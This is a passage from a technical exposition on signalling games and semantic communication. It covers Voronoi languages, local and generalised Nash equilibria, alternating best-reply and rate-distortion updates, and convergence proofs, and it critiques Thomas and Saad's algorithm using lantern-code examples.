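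Lines through the centre of the square at other angles don't give equilibria. For example, the line from a height of 0.1 on the left side to 0.9 on the right has a slope of 0.8, but the line halfway between the two pieces' centres of gravity has a slope of only about 0.68. Some states are therefore nearer to the other piece's prototype, and the speaker would want to change the boundary.

### A strict equilibrium that both players could leave

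The diagonal split is a strict equilibrium, but the players can improve on it with an arbitrarily small change if they make it together. Suppose the speaker tilts the boundary so that it runs from height a on the left to 1 − a on the right, and the listener moves both prototypes to the centres of gravity of the new pieces. Jäger and colleagues use this family of changes to show that the diagonal language is unstable. Working out the loss gives

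1/9 − a²(1 − a)²/9

The loss starts to fall as soon as a rises above 0 and reaches 5/48 at a = ½, where the boundary is horizontal. The table shows the case a = 0.1.

| Who changes | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 0.1111 |
| Only the speaker | 0.1122 |
| Only the listener | 0.1131 |
| Both players | 0.1102 |

If the speaker tilts by a small amount a and the listener by a small amount b, the change in loss is approximately (a² − 4ab + 2b²)/9. Both squared terms are positive, so the loss rises if only one player tilts. When a and b are equal, the middle term outweighs the squared terms and the loss falls. A point where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others is called a saddle. Jäger and colleagues confirm that this is one by showing that, if the speaker always replies optimally, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the prototypes has one negative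 eigenvalue out of four.

In a rectangle that isn't a square, the diagonal split is no longer an equilibrium at all, but there can be two stable straight splits of different quality. Suppose the sides are 0.9 and 1. Cutting the long side in half gives a loss of about 0.080 by Jäger and colleagues' formula, and cutting the short side in half gives about 0.090. (The formula uses a density of 1, which adds up to only 0.9 over this rectangle. As averages per state, the losses are 0.088 and 0.100.)

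Both splits are local minima of the loss, so no small change improves either, even if both players make it. To get from the worse split to the better one, the players would have to turn the boundary a long way and accept a higher loss during part of the turn. Jäger and colleagues prove that languages of this kind are stable under several models of evolution in which more successful strategies spread.

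The worse split is a local minimum only if the short side is more than about 82% of the long one. In a rectangle with sides of 0.8 and 1, it is a saddle, like the diagonal split of the square, but it is still a strict equilibrium.

The number of candidate equilibria grows with the number of signals. For three signals on the square, Jäger and colleagues describe four types of Voronoi language, only one of which was stable in their tests. When there are many signals, the shape of the cells also affects the loss. On a square whose opposite edges are joined, so that no borders distort the cells, n triangular cells give a loss of about 0.192/n, squares 0.167/n and hexagons 0.160/n. Moving from an equilibrium with square cells to the hexagonal one therefore lowers the loss by only about 4%.

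### Local equilibria

In larger games, checking every possible change of strategy is usually impractical. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, define a weaker condition that considers only nearby strategies. For a speaker and a listener with payoffs U_s and U_l, a protocol (s\*, l\*) is a local Nash equilibrium if there are open sets W_s around s\* and W_l around l\* such that

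U_s(s\*, l\*) ≥ U_s(s, l\*) for every s in W_s

U_l(s\*, l\*) ≥ U_l(s\*, l) for every l in W_l

A local equilibrium (s\*, l\*) is strict if the inequalities are strict for every strategy other than s\* and l\*. If W_s and W_l contain all the players' strategies, it is a global Nash equilibrium, the ordinary kind.

The advantage is that derivatives at a single point can establish a local equilibrium. A point is a local equilibrium if each player's payoff has zero slope in that player's own strategy and curves downwards in every direction the player can move. The diagonal split meets these conditions because they leave out the cross terms, which describe what happens when both players move. Without the cross term −4ab, only the two positive terms in the loss remain. Checking whether a protocol is also a local maximum of a shared payoff requires including the cross terms.

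In the lantern game, every local equilibrium is a global one. With the listener's strategy fixed, the speaker's average payoff is linear in the probabilities s(u|z). So if some distant strategy were better, mixing a little of it into the current strategy would give a nearby strategy that is also better. The same argument works for the listener, and for any payoff that is concave in the player's own strategy, meaning that a mixture of two strategies earns at least the corresponding average of their payoffs.

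Concavity also helps to show that an equilibrium exists. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) restates the standard result that a game has at least one equilibrium if the strategy sets are convex, closed and bounded, and the payoffs are continuous and concave in each player's own strategy. In Thomas and Saad's game, the speaker's objective is concave for a fixed listener, but the listener's objective is not concave for a fixed speaker. The listener may therefore have several readings that are each better than any nearby reading but not equally good, so Thomas and Saad look for a local equilibrium.

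### Generalised equilibria

Their game also has a constraint that ties the speaker's choices to the listener's. Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, give the general definition. Each player i minimises an objective f_i, but the strategies permitted to that player form a set X_i(x_−i) that depends on x_−i, the strategies of everyone else. A combination of strategies x\* is a generalised Nash equilibrium if, for every player, x_i\* belongs to X_i(x_−i\*) and

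f_i(x_i\*, x_−i\*) ≤ f_i(x_i, x_−i\*) for every x_i in X_i(x_−i\*)

If the permitted sets don't depend on the other players, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

A constraint can leave a player with no permitted strategy. This happens to the sexton when signals are free, surprisal is limited to half a bit, and the riders give land and sea a probability of ½ each whatever the lanterns show. The riders' surprisal is then 1 bit under every code, so no equilibrium includes this strategy of theirs.

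Shared limits can also produce many equilibria. In one of Facchinei and Kanzow's examples, the first player chooses x and wants it as close as possible to 1, the second chooses y and wants it as close as possible to ½, and x + y must not exceed 1. Every pair with x + y = 1 and x between ½ and 1 is an equilibrium, because neither player can get closer to their target without breaking the limit.

Facchinei and Kanzow report an objection that such a problem isn't really a game, because players who choose at the same time cannot know which of their own strategies are permitted. The economist Tatsuro Ichiishi called it a "pseudo-game" in 1983. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that there can be mechanisms that make the players satisfy the constraints, and that an engineer can also compute an equilibrium and implement it without anyone playing. Thomas and Saad's devices have such a mechanism. During training,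 the listener reports its surprisal to the speaker, so the speaker has the information it needs to stay within the limit.

### A global equilibrium need not be unique

Thomas and Saad take their definition of a local equilibrium from Ratliff and colleagues but add that the equilibrium is unique when the neighbourhoods are the whole strategy sets. Enlarging the neighbourhoods in this way makes the equilibrium global, meaning that no player can gain from any change of strategy made alone. It doesn't make the equilibrium unique, because there may be other global equilibria.

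Lewis's two signalling systems are a counterexample, since both lantern codes are global equilibria.

Ratliff and colleagues give an example with infinitely many equilibria. Betty and Sue occupy adjoining rooms and choose settings x and y. Betty's cost is x²/2 − xy and Sue's is y²/2 − xy, so each does best by matching the other's setting. Every point with x = y is therefore a strict global equilibrium. Yet a small change in the costs can eliminate even strict equilibria. If Betty's cost increases by εx, her best setting becomes y − ε while Sue's is still x, so the game has no equilibrium for any nonzero ε, however small. Ratliff and colleagues give an additional condition on the derivatives, including the cross terms, which guarantees that an equilibrium is isolated from other equilibria and survives small changes in the payoffs.

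Thomas and Saad say elsewhere that the equilibrium of their own game cannot be unique, because the objectives are not jointly concave in the two strategies. That doesn't follow either, since a game without concavity can still have only one equilibrium. A better reason is the symmetry that makes the two lantern codes equally good. In their convergence tests, signals come in groups of five with the same cost, so swapping two signals within a group in both players' strategies gives another equilibrium.

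The mistake could mislead an engineer into expecting devices from two separately trained pairs to understand each other.

### Voronoi regions for meanings

Thomas and Saad use the work of Jäger and colleagues, who give a similar analysis, to describe the case with fewer signals than states. They replace ordinary distance with a semantic distance between the true state z and the reconstructed state ẑ. This distance is the sum of the information z gives about each conclusion that follows from z but not from ẑ. They conclude that the listener extracts the most semantic information when the speaker divides the states into a Voronoi tessellation under this distance.

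Part of the result holds for any loss. A speaker who wants to minimise the loss should send the signal whose reconstruction has the lowest loss in the current state, and for each signal the listener should choose the reconstruction with the lowest average loss. But several other properties of Voronoi languages depend on the geometry of Euclidean distance.

Cells are always convex under Euclidean distance, but not under every other distance. In Euclidean space, the points nearer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Each cell is the overlap of such half-spaces, so it is convex. With city-block distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical differences, a cell can be non-convex. Suppose the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (2, 1). The points (1.4, 0) and (0.4, 2) are both nearer to the first, but the point halfway between them, (0.9, 1), is nearer to the second.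 With a semantic distance, there may be no state halfway between two others.

The conditional mean is another. It minimises squared Euclidean distance, but one cannot in general average two sets of conclusions to get a state with the average meaning. Strictness can also fail, because if two states lead to the same conclusions, the listener can use either as the reconstruction and has no unique best reply. This may be harmless in a practical task, but the theorem that identifies Voronoi languages with strict equilibria no longer applies.

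Thomas and Saad's distance also counts only the conclusions a listener misses, not the extra ones they draw. Suppose "many by sea" implies that the riders should defend the shore and send for reinforcements, while "few by sea" implies only the first. Riders who reconstruct "few" when the truth is "many" miss a conclusion, so the distance is positive. If they reconstruct "many" when the truth is "few", the distance is 0, even though they send for reinforcements they don't need. A listener who minimises this distance should therefore always reconstruct "many" when one signal covers both states. The similarity measure in the listener's objective does penalise the extra conclusion, so the two measures can favour different reconstructions.

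Finally, the argument assumes that the speaker wants the reconstruction to be as close as possible to the truth, whereas Thomas and Saad's speaker wants to send as little semantic information as the constraint allows. A Voronoi tessellation is a best reply for the first speaker, but showing that it is one for the second would take a separate proof.

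## Running the alternating optimisation

We can use best replies to find a protocol as well as to test one. The procedure starts with any listener strategy, switches the speaker to a best reply to it, then switches the listener to a best reply to the new speaker strategy, and repeats until neither strategy changes. Each step is easy because only one player moves at a time.

### Exact best replies

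With finitely many states and signals, payoffs of 1 and 0, and a context that both players see, the steps are:

1. Choose a starting listener strategy l(z|u,c).
2. For each context and each state possible in it, let the speaker send the signal with the highest l(z|u,c).
3. For each context and signal, let the listener choose the state with the highest p(z|c)s(u|z,c).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither strategy changes.

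A speaker who doesn't see the context must use the same rule in every context, so in step 2 it sends the signal u with the highest average chance of success, Σ_c p(c|z) l(z|u,c).

Alternating optimisation takes one round in the lantern game. Suppose the riders lean slightly towards the historical code, reading one lantern as land 60% of the time and two lanterns as sea 60% of the time. The sexton's best reply is to use the historical code every time, and the riders' best reply to that is to trust it completely.

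In larger games, the result can depend on how the players break ties. Suppose there are three equally likely states and the listener starts with these probabilities:

| Signal | Read as state 1 | Read as state 2 | Read as state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The speaker looks down each column and finds that A is best for states 1 and 2, and C is best for state 3. The listener should now read C as state 3 and A as either state 1 or state 2. The speaker never sends B, so any reading of it is a best reply. If the listener reads A as state 1 and B as state 2, the speaker starts sending B in state 2 and the code becomes perfect. If the listener reads B as state 3, the players stay at a success rate of two in three when they change strategy only for a gain, but they can leave it if they break ties at random.

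### Nearest prototypes and means

For continuous states with squared distance as the loss, the two best replies are the nearest prototype and the mean:

1. Choose a starting prototype for each signal.
2. In each state, let the speaker send the signal with the nearest prototype.
3. Move each prototype to the mean of the states in which the speaker sends its signal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prototypes stop moving.

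Engineers call this procedure Lloyd's algorithm and use it to design quantisers, which round a continuous measurement to one of a few values. Statisticians apply the same steps to a finite set of observations and call the method k-means clustering. Jäger and colleagues describe k-means in game-theoretic terms as iterated best response.

Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two prototypes start at 0.1 and 0.3. The threshold between the signals is then 0.2. Each prototype moves to the midpoint of its interval, so the first stays at 0.1 and the second moves to 0.6. That moves the threshold to 0.35. Each round halves the threshold's distance from its equilibrium value of ½.

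| Round | Threshold | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.0433 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.0265 |
| 3 | 0.425 | 0.0222 |
| 4 | 0.4625 | 0.0212 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.0208 |

Exact means are harder to calculate when there are many signals or the states are not equally likely. Jäger and colleagues therefore draw a random sample of states in each round, assign each to its nearest prototype and move the prototypes to the sample means. Sampling also tests whether an equilibrium is stable. An exact run that starts at the diagonal split of the square stays there, but small errors in the sample means can push a run away from an unstable equilibrium.

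One of their runs, with three signals on a square, started from an unstable equilibrium. The cells soon lost their original arrangement. By round 100 the run had settled at a second unstable equilibrium, where it stayed for some time, and by round 1,000 it had reached the stable one. Someone who stopped the run at round 100 could have mistaken the second equilibrium for the final answer.

### The soft version

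An exact best reply ignores how much better one signal is than another, and it takes no account of how much information the speaker transmits. A soft version does both. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, derived one from rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how far a sender can compress a message if the receiver tolerates some error. Their players minimise

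I(Z;U) + λ × average of [κ(u) − log l(z|u)]

The first term is the information transmitted. The second is the signal's cost plus the listener's surprisal, multiplied by the understanding weight λ. The steps are:

1. Choose a starting listener strategy l(z|u) and starting signal frequencies s(u), with no probability equal to 0.
2. Set the speaker's new strategy in proportion to s(u) exp(λ[log l(z|u) − κ(u)]), scaled so that the probabilities for each state add up to 1.
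3. Recalculate the signal frequencies, s(u) = Σ_z p(z)s(u|z).
4. Update the listener by Bayes' rule, l(z|u) = p(z)s(u|z)/s(u).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the strategies stop changing.

The logarithm in step 2 is natural, so when signals are free the exponential equals l(z|u) raised to the power λ. The starting probabilities must not be 0, because a probability of 0 stays 0. If the listener never reads u as z, the speaker never sends u in state z, and Bayes' rule then sets the listener's probability of z given u to 0 again. For the same reason, a signal whose frequency falls to 0 is never used again.

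The lantern game is small enough to work by hand. Land and sea are equally likely, lanterns are free, and both signals start with a frequency of ½. The riders again start 60% right, so their odds of being right are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. When the troops come by land, the sexton's odds of showing one lantern rather than two are 1.5^λ. When they come by sea, his odds of showing two rather than one are the same. The two signals therefore remain equally frequent, and Bayes' rule gives the riders the same odds as the sexton, so each round raises the odds to the power λ.

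| Round | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 (60%) | 1.5 (60%) | 1.5 (60%) |
| 1 | 2.25 (69%) | 1.5 (60%) | 1.22 (55%) |
| 2 | 5.06 (84%) | 1.5 (60%) | 1.11 (53%) |
| 3 | 25.6 (96%) | 1.5 (60%) | 1.05 (51%) |

With λ = 2, the slight initial bias grows into a nearly perfect code. With λ = 1 nothing changes, and with λ = 0.5 the players gradually lose the code they had. They are still minimising their objective, because at that weight sending the information would add more to the objective than the lower surprisal would remove. The starting point determines which code they learn. If the riders had started 40% right, λ = 2 would have led to the swapped code.

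The procedure is related to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes as an alternating minimisation and uses to find the lowest average error at a given transmission rate. In the classical algorithm, the penalty for each kind of error is fixed in advance, but here it includes the listener's surprisal, so it changes whenever the listener does.

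Zaslavsky and colleagues developed their method from the Rational Speech Act framework, which models conversation as a speaker and a listener reasoning about each other. Its standard speaker has no factor s(u) in step 2. Leaving out this factor makes no difference in the lantern example, where both signals are always equally frequent, but it does elsewhere. In one simulation, the researchers added a word that fitted every object. With λ = 0.5, the standard speaker used all the words almost at random, while the speaker with s(u) used only the added word.

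Other researchers had conjectured that more rounds of this reasoning always make communication more successful. Zaslavsky and colleagues disproved this with the standard version. When they started from the same listener, communication improved with λ = 1.2 but got worse with λ = 0.9.

They also compared both versions with an experiment in which people heard a word and guessed which object the speaker meant. The version with s(u) fitted best after five rounds with λ = 1.2, with a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers. The standard version did about as well after one round. Running either for longer generally made the fit worse, so a model meant to predict human listeners may need only a few rounds.

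### Adding context

When both players see the context, they can run the soft updates separately for each context. Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision*, did this for a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured squares and the listener must pick it out. They first trained a neural network to score how well each description fits a single colour, without reference to the other two. They used these scores to define the starting listener, then ran the standard updates to adapt the descriptions to the three colours shown.

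The starting listener chose the right colour in 83.4% of the test games. One round of alternation raised this to 87.3%. Nine steps of gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time, reached 87.4%. Both methods did better than a model trained on descriptions that people had given in context, which scored 85.7%.

Exact alternation was intractable on the full dataset, so Hu and colleagues made this comparison using only games with the 100 most common descriptions. Alternation also starts from scratch in every context, whereas a network could carry over what it has learned. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) also discusses gradient training of signalling games, including an objective that trades information against the listener's surprisal.

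Alternation improved accuracy but, overall, made the speaker's choices less like people's than they had been at the start. For one greyish target, people said "gray" but the alternating speaker said "blue". Hu and colleagues suggest that "blue" set the target further apart from the other two colours.

### Thomas and Saad's updates

Thomas and Saad also use a soft speaker. In the notation used here, the speaker's new strategy is proportional to

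s(u) exp(−λ[κ(u) − log l(z|u,c)] / [p(z|c)S(z|c)])

This is the soft update with a different weight for each state. The single λ becomes λ/[p(z|c)S(z|c)], where S(z|c) is the semantic information in the state.

Suppose land and sea are equally likely, λ = 1, and the semantic information is 1 for land and 4 for sea. The weights are then 1/(½ × 1) = 2 for land and 1/(½ × 4) = ½ for sea. If the riders initially interpret each signal correctly 60% of the time, then after the first update the sexton sends the correct signal with probability 69% for land, the state that matters less, but only 55% for sea.

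Thomas and Saad interpret the formula differently. They say the speaker avoids short signals for highly informative states, because short signals are more ambiguous, and therefore uses more bits. But these states have a low weight, which makes the speaker less sensitive to ambiguity as well as to cost. When a state has no new information, the weight becomes infinite and the speaker always sends the signal with the lowest total of cost and surprisal. They conclude that the speaker then sends nothing, which follows only if silence is one of the available signals and has the lowest total.

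The state's probability appears in the formula because the derivation applies it to the information but not to the cost and surprisal. If all three are averaged over the states, p(z|c) cancels and the weight is λ/S(z|c). Otherwise, a state with a probability of 0.05 gets ten times the weight of an equally informative state with a probability of 0.5.

The listener's update does not follow Bayes' rule. It is

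l_new(ẑ|u,c) = [l_old(ẑ|u,c)/p(u)] × exp(−μ_u / [s(u|z)S(ẑ|c)Z(ẑ,z)])

Z(ẑ,z) is the similarity between the reconstructed state and the true one, and μ_u is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Readings with a larger product in the square brackets lose less probability, so the listener gradually shifts towards them.

To compare the formula with Bayes' rule, we can treat each reading in turn as the true state, so that its similarity is 1, and give both states the same semantic information. Suppose the sexton shows the correct number of lanterns 60% of the time and the riders have no idea what the lanterns mean. Bayes' rule raises the riders' confidence in the correct reading from 50% to 60% in one step, and it stays there. The formula raises it to 57% and then, if the sexton's strategy stays the same, to 64% and eventually to certainty. A listener who updates too often between the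 speaker's turns therefore becomes overconfident.

In their derivation, Thomas and Saad approximate the non-concave part of the listener's objective with a straight line and assume that each state is likely after only one signal. This assumption may hold once the players have learned a good code, but it is false at the uniform start that they use for the first task.

### The full algorithm

Their Algorithm 1 combines these updates:

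1. For the first task, give both players uniform strategies. For each later task, start with the strategies that the players had at the end of the previous one.
2. Set the multipliers, including λ, to large values.
3. In every context, update the speaker and the listener, then adjust the multipliers by bisection until the constraints hold.
4. Repeat step 3 until the strategies stop changing.

Bisection finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Suppose lanterns are free, the riders are 60% right, and the limit on average surprisal is 0.9 bits. In the plain soft version, a larger λ makes the sexton choose the better-understood signal more often, which lowers the surprisal but transmits more information. The designer therefore wants the smallest λ that meets the limit. If the search starts with a range from 0 to 8, it goes as follows:

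| λ tried | Average surprisal | Next range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 bits, within the limit | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 0.92 bits, too high | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 0.87 bits, within the limit | 2 to 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.89 bits, within the limit | 2 to 2.5 |

The search for the multiplier converges to about 2.34. No multiplier can meet a limit below 0.74 bits, because these riders have that much surprisal even when the sexton always sends the better signal. With a uniform listener and 20 possible states, the surprisal is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, whatever the speaker does, so early in a run there may be no multiplier that meets the constraint.

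### Why a uniform start can get stuck

If all signals have the same cost and the listener interprets them the same way, the exponential in the speaker's update is the same for every signal, so the new strategy is the old signal frequencies. If the states are also equally likely and equally informative, the listener's strategy doesn't change either, and the uniform start is already a fixed point. If the states differ, the listener may come to favour some of them, but its preferences are the same after every signal, so the signals still mean nothing.

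Unequal costs don't help in the plain soft version, because they push the speaker towards the lower-cost signals by the same amount in every state. They can help in Thomas and Saad's version, where the push depends on the state. Suppose one lantern costs 1 and two cost 2, with the earlier weights of 2 for land and ½ for sea. If the riders have no idea what the lanterns mean, the sexton shows one lantern 88% of the time for land but only 62% for sea. Two lanterns are then evidence of an attack by sea, and a Bayesian listener who saw them would put its probability at 76%.

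Signals with the same cost remain interchangeable even then. In Thomas and Saad's simulations, the signals within each group of five have the same cost, so 20 signals would behave like four from an exactly uniform start. Their main convergence test has only five signals, which all cost the same if they form a single group.

Yet Thomas and Saad report that the speaker's final strategy depended on the state and the context, so something in their runs must have broken the symmetry. A designer can break it deliberately by adding a little random noise to the starting strategies. In the lantern game with λ = 2, riders who start 51% right pass 90% after six rounds, and riders who start 50.1% right need ten. The symmetry also breaks if the listener already knows some of the language, as in the colour game, or if a code is carried over from an earlier task.

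### How fast it ran

Thomas and Saad tested their algorithm in 2022 with 100 states and 35 contexts, each allowing between 5 and 20 states. It reached a normalised mean squared error of −50 decibels, or one part in 100,000, after about 20 communication rounds. They don't define the error. With only five signals available, the listener can distinguish at most five of the 20 states in the largest contexts from a single signal, so the figure probably measures how much the strategies were still changing rather than how well the listener recovered the state.

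They also ran a series of tasks with different sets of states. The first task took 30 rounds and the fourth took 10, which they present as evidence that the language becomes less dependent on the task. The warm start probably saves some rounds whenever the tasks overlap, because the players can keep using the signals that still work.

They report that their method converged three times faster than a scheme by Seo, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Semantics-Native Communication via Contextual Reasoning*. In that scheme, each agent holds an imaginary conversation with a copy of its partner before sending anything. The agent keeps one table of joint probabilities for states and signals from the speaker's point of view, P_s, and one from the listener's, P_l. It then repeats four steps:

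1. Average the two tables, M = wP_s + (1 − w)P_l.
2. Replace P_s with M raised to the power α, scaled to add up to 1.
3. Average the tables again.
4. Replace P_l with M raised to the power β, scaled in the same way.

Seo and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with pictures of a rabbit sitting, a rabbit jumping, and a rabbit jumping into a ring. The speaker may use only one of the words "rabbit", "jumping" and "ring". Suppose the speaker starts by choosing at random among the words that fit a picture, the listener starts by choosing at random among the pictures that fit a word, and all pictures and words are equally likely. With w = ½, the first average is:

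| Picture | "Rabbit" | "Jumping" | "Ring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Jumping | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Jumping into a ring | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

"Jumping" and the second picture are already each other's best match. Powers above 1 widen the gap between this match and the alternatives.

In Seo and colleagues' simulations, which used 100 states and 100 signals, faster convergence meant less reliable communication. Setting both powers to 2 made the tables converge within about 20 steps, but a single signal then led to the right state less than half the time. With powers close to 1, the success rate approached 100%, but only after about 200 steps. Errors in an agent's model of its partner also reduced reliability, though rounding the starting tables made the scheme more robust.

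The claimed threefold speed-up is therefore hard to interpret, because Thomas and Saad don't report which powers they used for the comparison. The two kinds of round also use different resources, since a round in their method uses the wireless link, while a step in the older scheme is a calculation inside one device.

Both schemes still appear in the literature review of *Semantic Communications for 6G* (2026), and *Compositional Semantic Communication for Physical AI* (2026) cites the newer one. There is little general theory to check the figure of 20 rounds against. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that theoretical work on how agents learn signalling games usually doesn't analyse the rate of convergence.

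## When alternation converges, and to what

Alternating optimisation may never converge, or it may converge to a poor protocol. If both players improve the same objective, a short proof shows that they reach an equilibrium. Thomas and Saad rely on a convergence proof that assumes a single objective, but their players have different objectives.

### One shared objective

Suppose both players receive the same average payoff U(s, l), and each changes strategy only when the change raises it. Over successive turns,

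U(s₀, l₀) ≤ U(s₁, l₀) ≤ U(s₁, l₁) ≤ U(s₂, l₁) ≤ …

and the payoff strictly rises whenever a strategy changes. The players can never return to a protocol they have left, because its payoff was lower. With finitely many states and signals there are only finitely many deterministic protocols (16 in the lantern game), so the changes must stop. They stop only when neither player can gain by changing alone, so the final protocol is a Nash equilibrium. Considering only deterministic strategies loses nothing, because at least one best reply is always deterministic.

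The players usually stop long before they have tried every protocol. With N equally likely states and payoffs of 1 and 0, a deterministic protocol's average payoff is a multiple of 1/N. Each change adds at least 1/N, so the players can change protocol at most N times.

The proof doesn't establish which equilibrium the players reach. They can stop at partial pooling, with a success rate of two in three, as easily as at a perfect code. In team theory, which studies people who share a goal but have different information, such a stopping point is called person-by-person optimal. No member can improve the team's result alone, but several might improve it together.

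In 1962 the economist Roy Radner gave conditions under which a person-by-person optimum is also the best the team can do. The main one is that the loss is jointly convex in everyone's decisions, so a mixture of two plans is never worse than the average of the two. Signalling games don't meet this condition. The two lantern codes each succeed every time, but if both players move halfway from one to the other, they choose at random and succeed half the time. The diagonal Voronoi language is another person-by-person optimum that the players could improve together.

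### Potential games

The same proof works for players with different payoffs if a single quantity rises whenever either player gains by changing strategy alone. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named these potential games in 1996. In an exact potential game, that quantity, called the potential, changes by the same amount as the payoff of the player who changed strategy.

Facchinei, Piccialli and Sciandrone (2010), in *Decomposition algorithms for generalized potential games*, point out a common case that is easy to recognise. If each player's objective is a shared term plus a term that depends only on that player's own strategy, the potential is the shared term plus all the private ones. Mühlenbernd's game has this form, because both players want communication to succeed, while only the speaker loses ε_s for being precise and only the listener loses ε_r for checking the context. Its potential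 is:

| | Listener ignores the context | Listener uses the context |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker uses four signals | 1 − ε_s | 1 − ε_s − ε_r |
| Speaker uses two signals | ½ | 1 − ε_r |

If the listener uses the context, a speaker who switches from four signals to two raises both the speaker's payoff and the potential by ε_s. Alternation therefore converges, even though the players prefer different codes. With ε_s = 0.02 and ε_r = 0.01, the potential is 0.98 at the precise code and 0.99 at the ambiguous one. Both codes are equilibria, and the players stay at whichever they reach first.

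*On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) describes potential games as those equivalent to games with identical interests. In these games, each player's payoff differs from a common payoff, the potential, only by an amount that the player cannot influence. In Mühlenbernd's game, for example, the speaker's payoff is the potential, plus ε_r if the listener checks the context, which the speaker doesn't control.

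### Continuous strategies

When strategies are probabilities or prototypes, the players can keep making smaller and smaller improvements forever. A convergence proof then has to be about limit points, the protocols that the players come arbitrarily close to again and again. At least one limit point exists if the strategy sets are closed and bounded.

With two players, every limit point (s\*, l\*) of the protocols (s_k, l_k) at the end of each round is a Nash equilibrium if the shared payoff is continuous, both players choose exact best replies, and neither player's set of permitted strategies changes.

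- The listener moves last in each round, so U(s_k, l_k) ≥ U(s_k, l) for every l. In the limit, U(s\*, l\*) ≥ U(s\*, l), so the listener cannot gain by changing alone.
- The speaker then moves to s_{k+1}, a best reply to l_k, so U(s_{k+1}, l_k) ≥ U(s, l_k) for every s. The payoff after this move lies between the payoffs at the ends of two successive rounds, and both of those approach U(s\*, l\*). In the limit, U(s\*, l\*) ≥ U(s, l\*), so the speaker cannot gain either.

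Luigi Grippo and Marco Sciandrone published a result of this kind for smooth objectives in 2000. In 2001, Paul Tseng gave conditions that also cover some nonsmooth objectives.

With three players, the argument can fail even if they all minimise the same function. Facchinei and colleagues adapt an example by M. J. D. Powell in which three players each choose a number between −10 and 10. When they take turns giving best replies, their choices cycle ever closer to six points, none of which is an equilibrium. The function equals 1 at all six points and −3 at (1, 1, 1).

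Ties between equally good replies cause the cycle. Hong, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2015), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Block-Structured Optimization Involving Big Data*, observe that at least two of the three players have many such replies at each of the six points. A small penalty for moving far from the current choice makes each reply unique and breaks the cycle. Choosing the next player at random also breaks it. An engineer who adds a relay between the speaker and the listener may need one of these precautions, because the relay is a third player.

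Exact best replies can also be hard to compute. *A Unified Convergence Analysis of Block Successive Minimization Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Hong and Luo, 2012) proves that players can minimise an approximation instead. The approximation must match the true cost's value and slope at the current point, and must never be below the true cost elsewhere. Any step that lowers the approximation then lowers the true cost by at least as much.

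Their convergence theorem also requires that the protocols whose cost is no higher than the starting one's form a closed and bounded set. All but one of the players must always have a unique best choice, so in a two-player game only one player needs it. The cost must also be regular, meaning that if no player can reduce it alone, no small joint change can reduce it to first order. When all the conditions hold, the players' strategies approach the set of stationary points, where no small joint change reduces the cost to first order.

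A cost with kinks can be irregular. Hong and colleagues give |3x + 4y| + |2x + y| as one example, which is 5 at (−4, 3) and 0 at (0, 0). Changing either number alone from (−4, 3) raises the cost, so two players who each control one number will stay there if they start there.

Even for a smooth cost, a stationary point need not be a minimum. The diagonal Voronoi language is stationary, and so is the uniform starting point of the soft updates, where the signals carry no information.

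### The objective can improve while understanding gets worse

With a fixed understanding weight λ, both players' soft updates have a shared objective, so the monotone argument applies to them. Zaslavsky and colleagues maximise this objective and prove that neither player's update lowers it. Since the objective is also bounded above, its value converges. The fixed points are stationary points of the objective, but not necessarily global maxima.

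Expected utility, which is minus the average sum of signal cost and surprisal, can still fall. The listener's update cannot lower it, because expected utility is the only part of the objective that the listener's strategy affects. Only the speaker's update can lower it, since the speaker may accept more surprisal in return for less communicative effort.

The same thing happened in the earlier lantern game with λ = 0.5, where the players gradually lost their code. The table tracks that game's objective, information plus λ times surprisal, when the riders start out 90% right.

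| Who has just moved | Information, in bits | Surprisal, in bits | Information + 0.5 × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexton | 0.189 | 0.944 | 0.661 |
| Riders | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.594 |
| Sexton | 0.052 | 0.995 | 0.550 |
| Riders | 0.052 | 0.948 | 0.526 |

The objective in the last column improves at every step and approaches 0.5. Surprisal falls when the riders move but rises again when the sexton does, and it eventually approaches 1 bit, the value for riders who are guessing. An engineer who tracked only the objective would not notice that the code was disappearing.

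### Opposed objectives

Suppose the sexton secretly works for the British. His payoff is 1 when the riders defend the wrong place, and theirs is 1 when they defend the right one. If the riders trust the historical code, he swaps the lanterns. They learn to read the lanterns the other way round, so he swaps back, and they return to the historical reading. Everyone is then back where they started, so the same four moves repeat.

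This game cannot have an exact potential. Each of the four moves gains 1 for the player who makes it, so the potential would have to rise by 4 around the loop and also return to its original value. In any game with an exact potential, the gains of the players who move must add up to zero around every closed loop.

The double agent's game has an equilibrium in which both sides choose their codes at random, but best replies don't lead to it. In fictitious play, another learning rule, each player gives the best reply to the average of the other's past choices. According to *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, it converges both in potential games and in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Subtracting ½ from every payoff makes the double agent's game zero-sum, so the players' average choices approach the equilibrium, where the riders learn nothing from the lanterns.

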